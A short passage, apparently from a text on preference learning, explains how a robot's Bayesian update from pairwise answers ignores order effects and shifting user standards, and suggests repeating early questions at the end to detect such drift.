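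The robot's Bayesian update multiplies the likelihoods of the answers, which ignores all of this. Shuffling the questions, as the virtual-reality study did, spreads order effects across participants but doesn't remove them for any one person. A robot with a single user could check for shifting standards by repeating a few early questions at the end. Random mistakes should change the answers in both directions, so if the user now picks the smoother motion in every answer that changed, their standards have probably shifted, and the robot should give more weight to the later answers.
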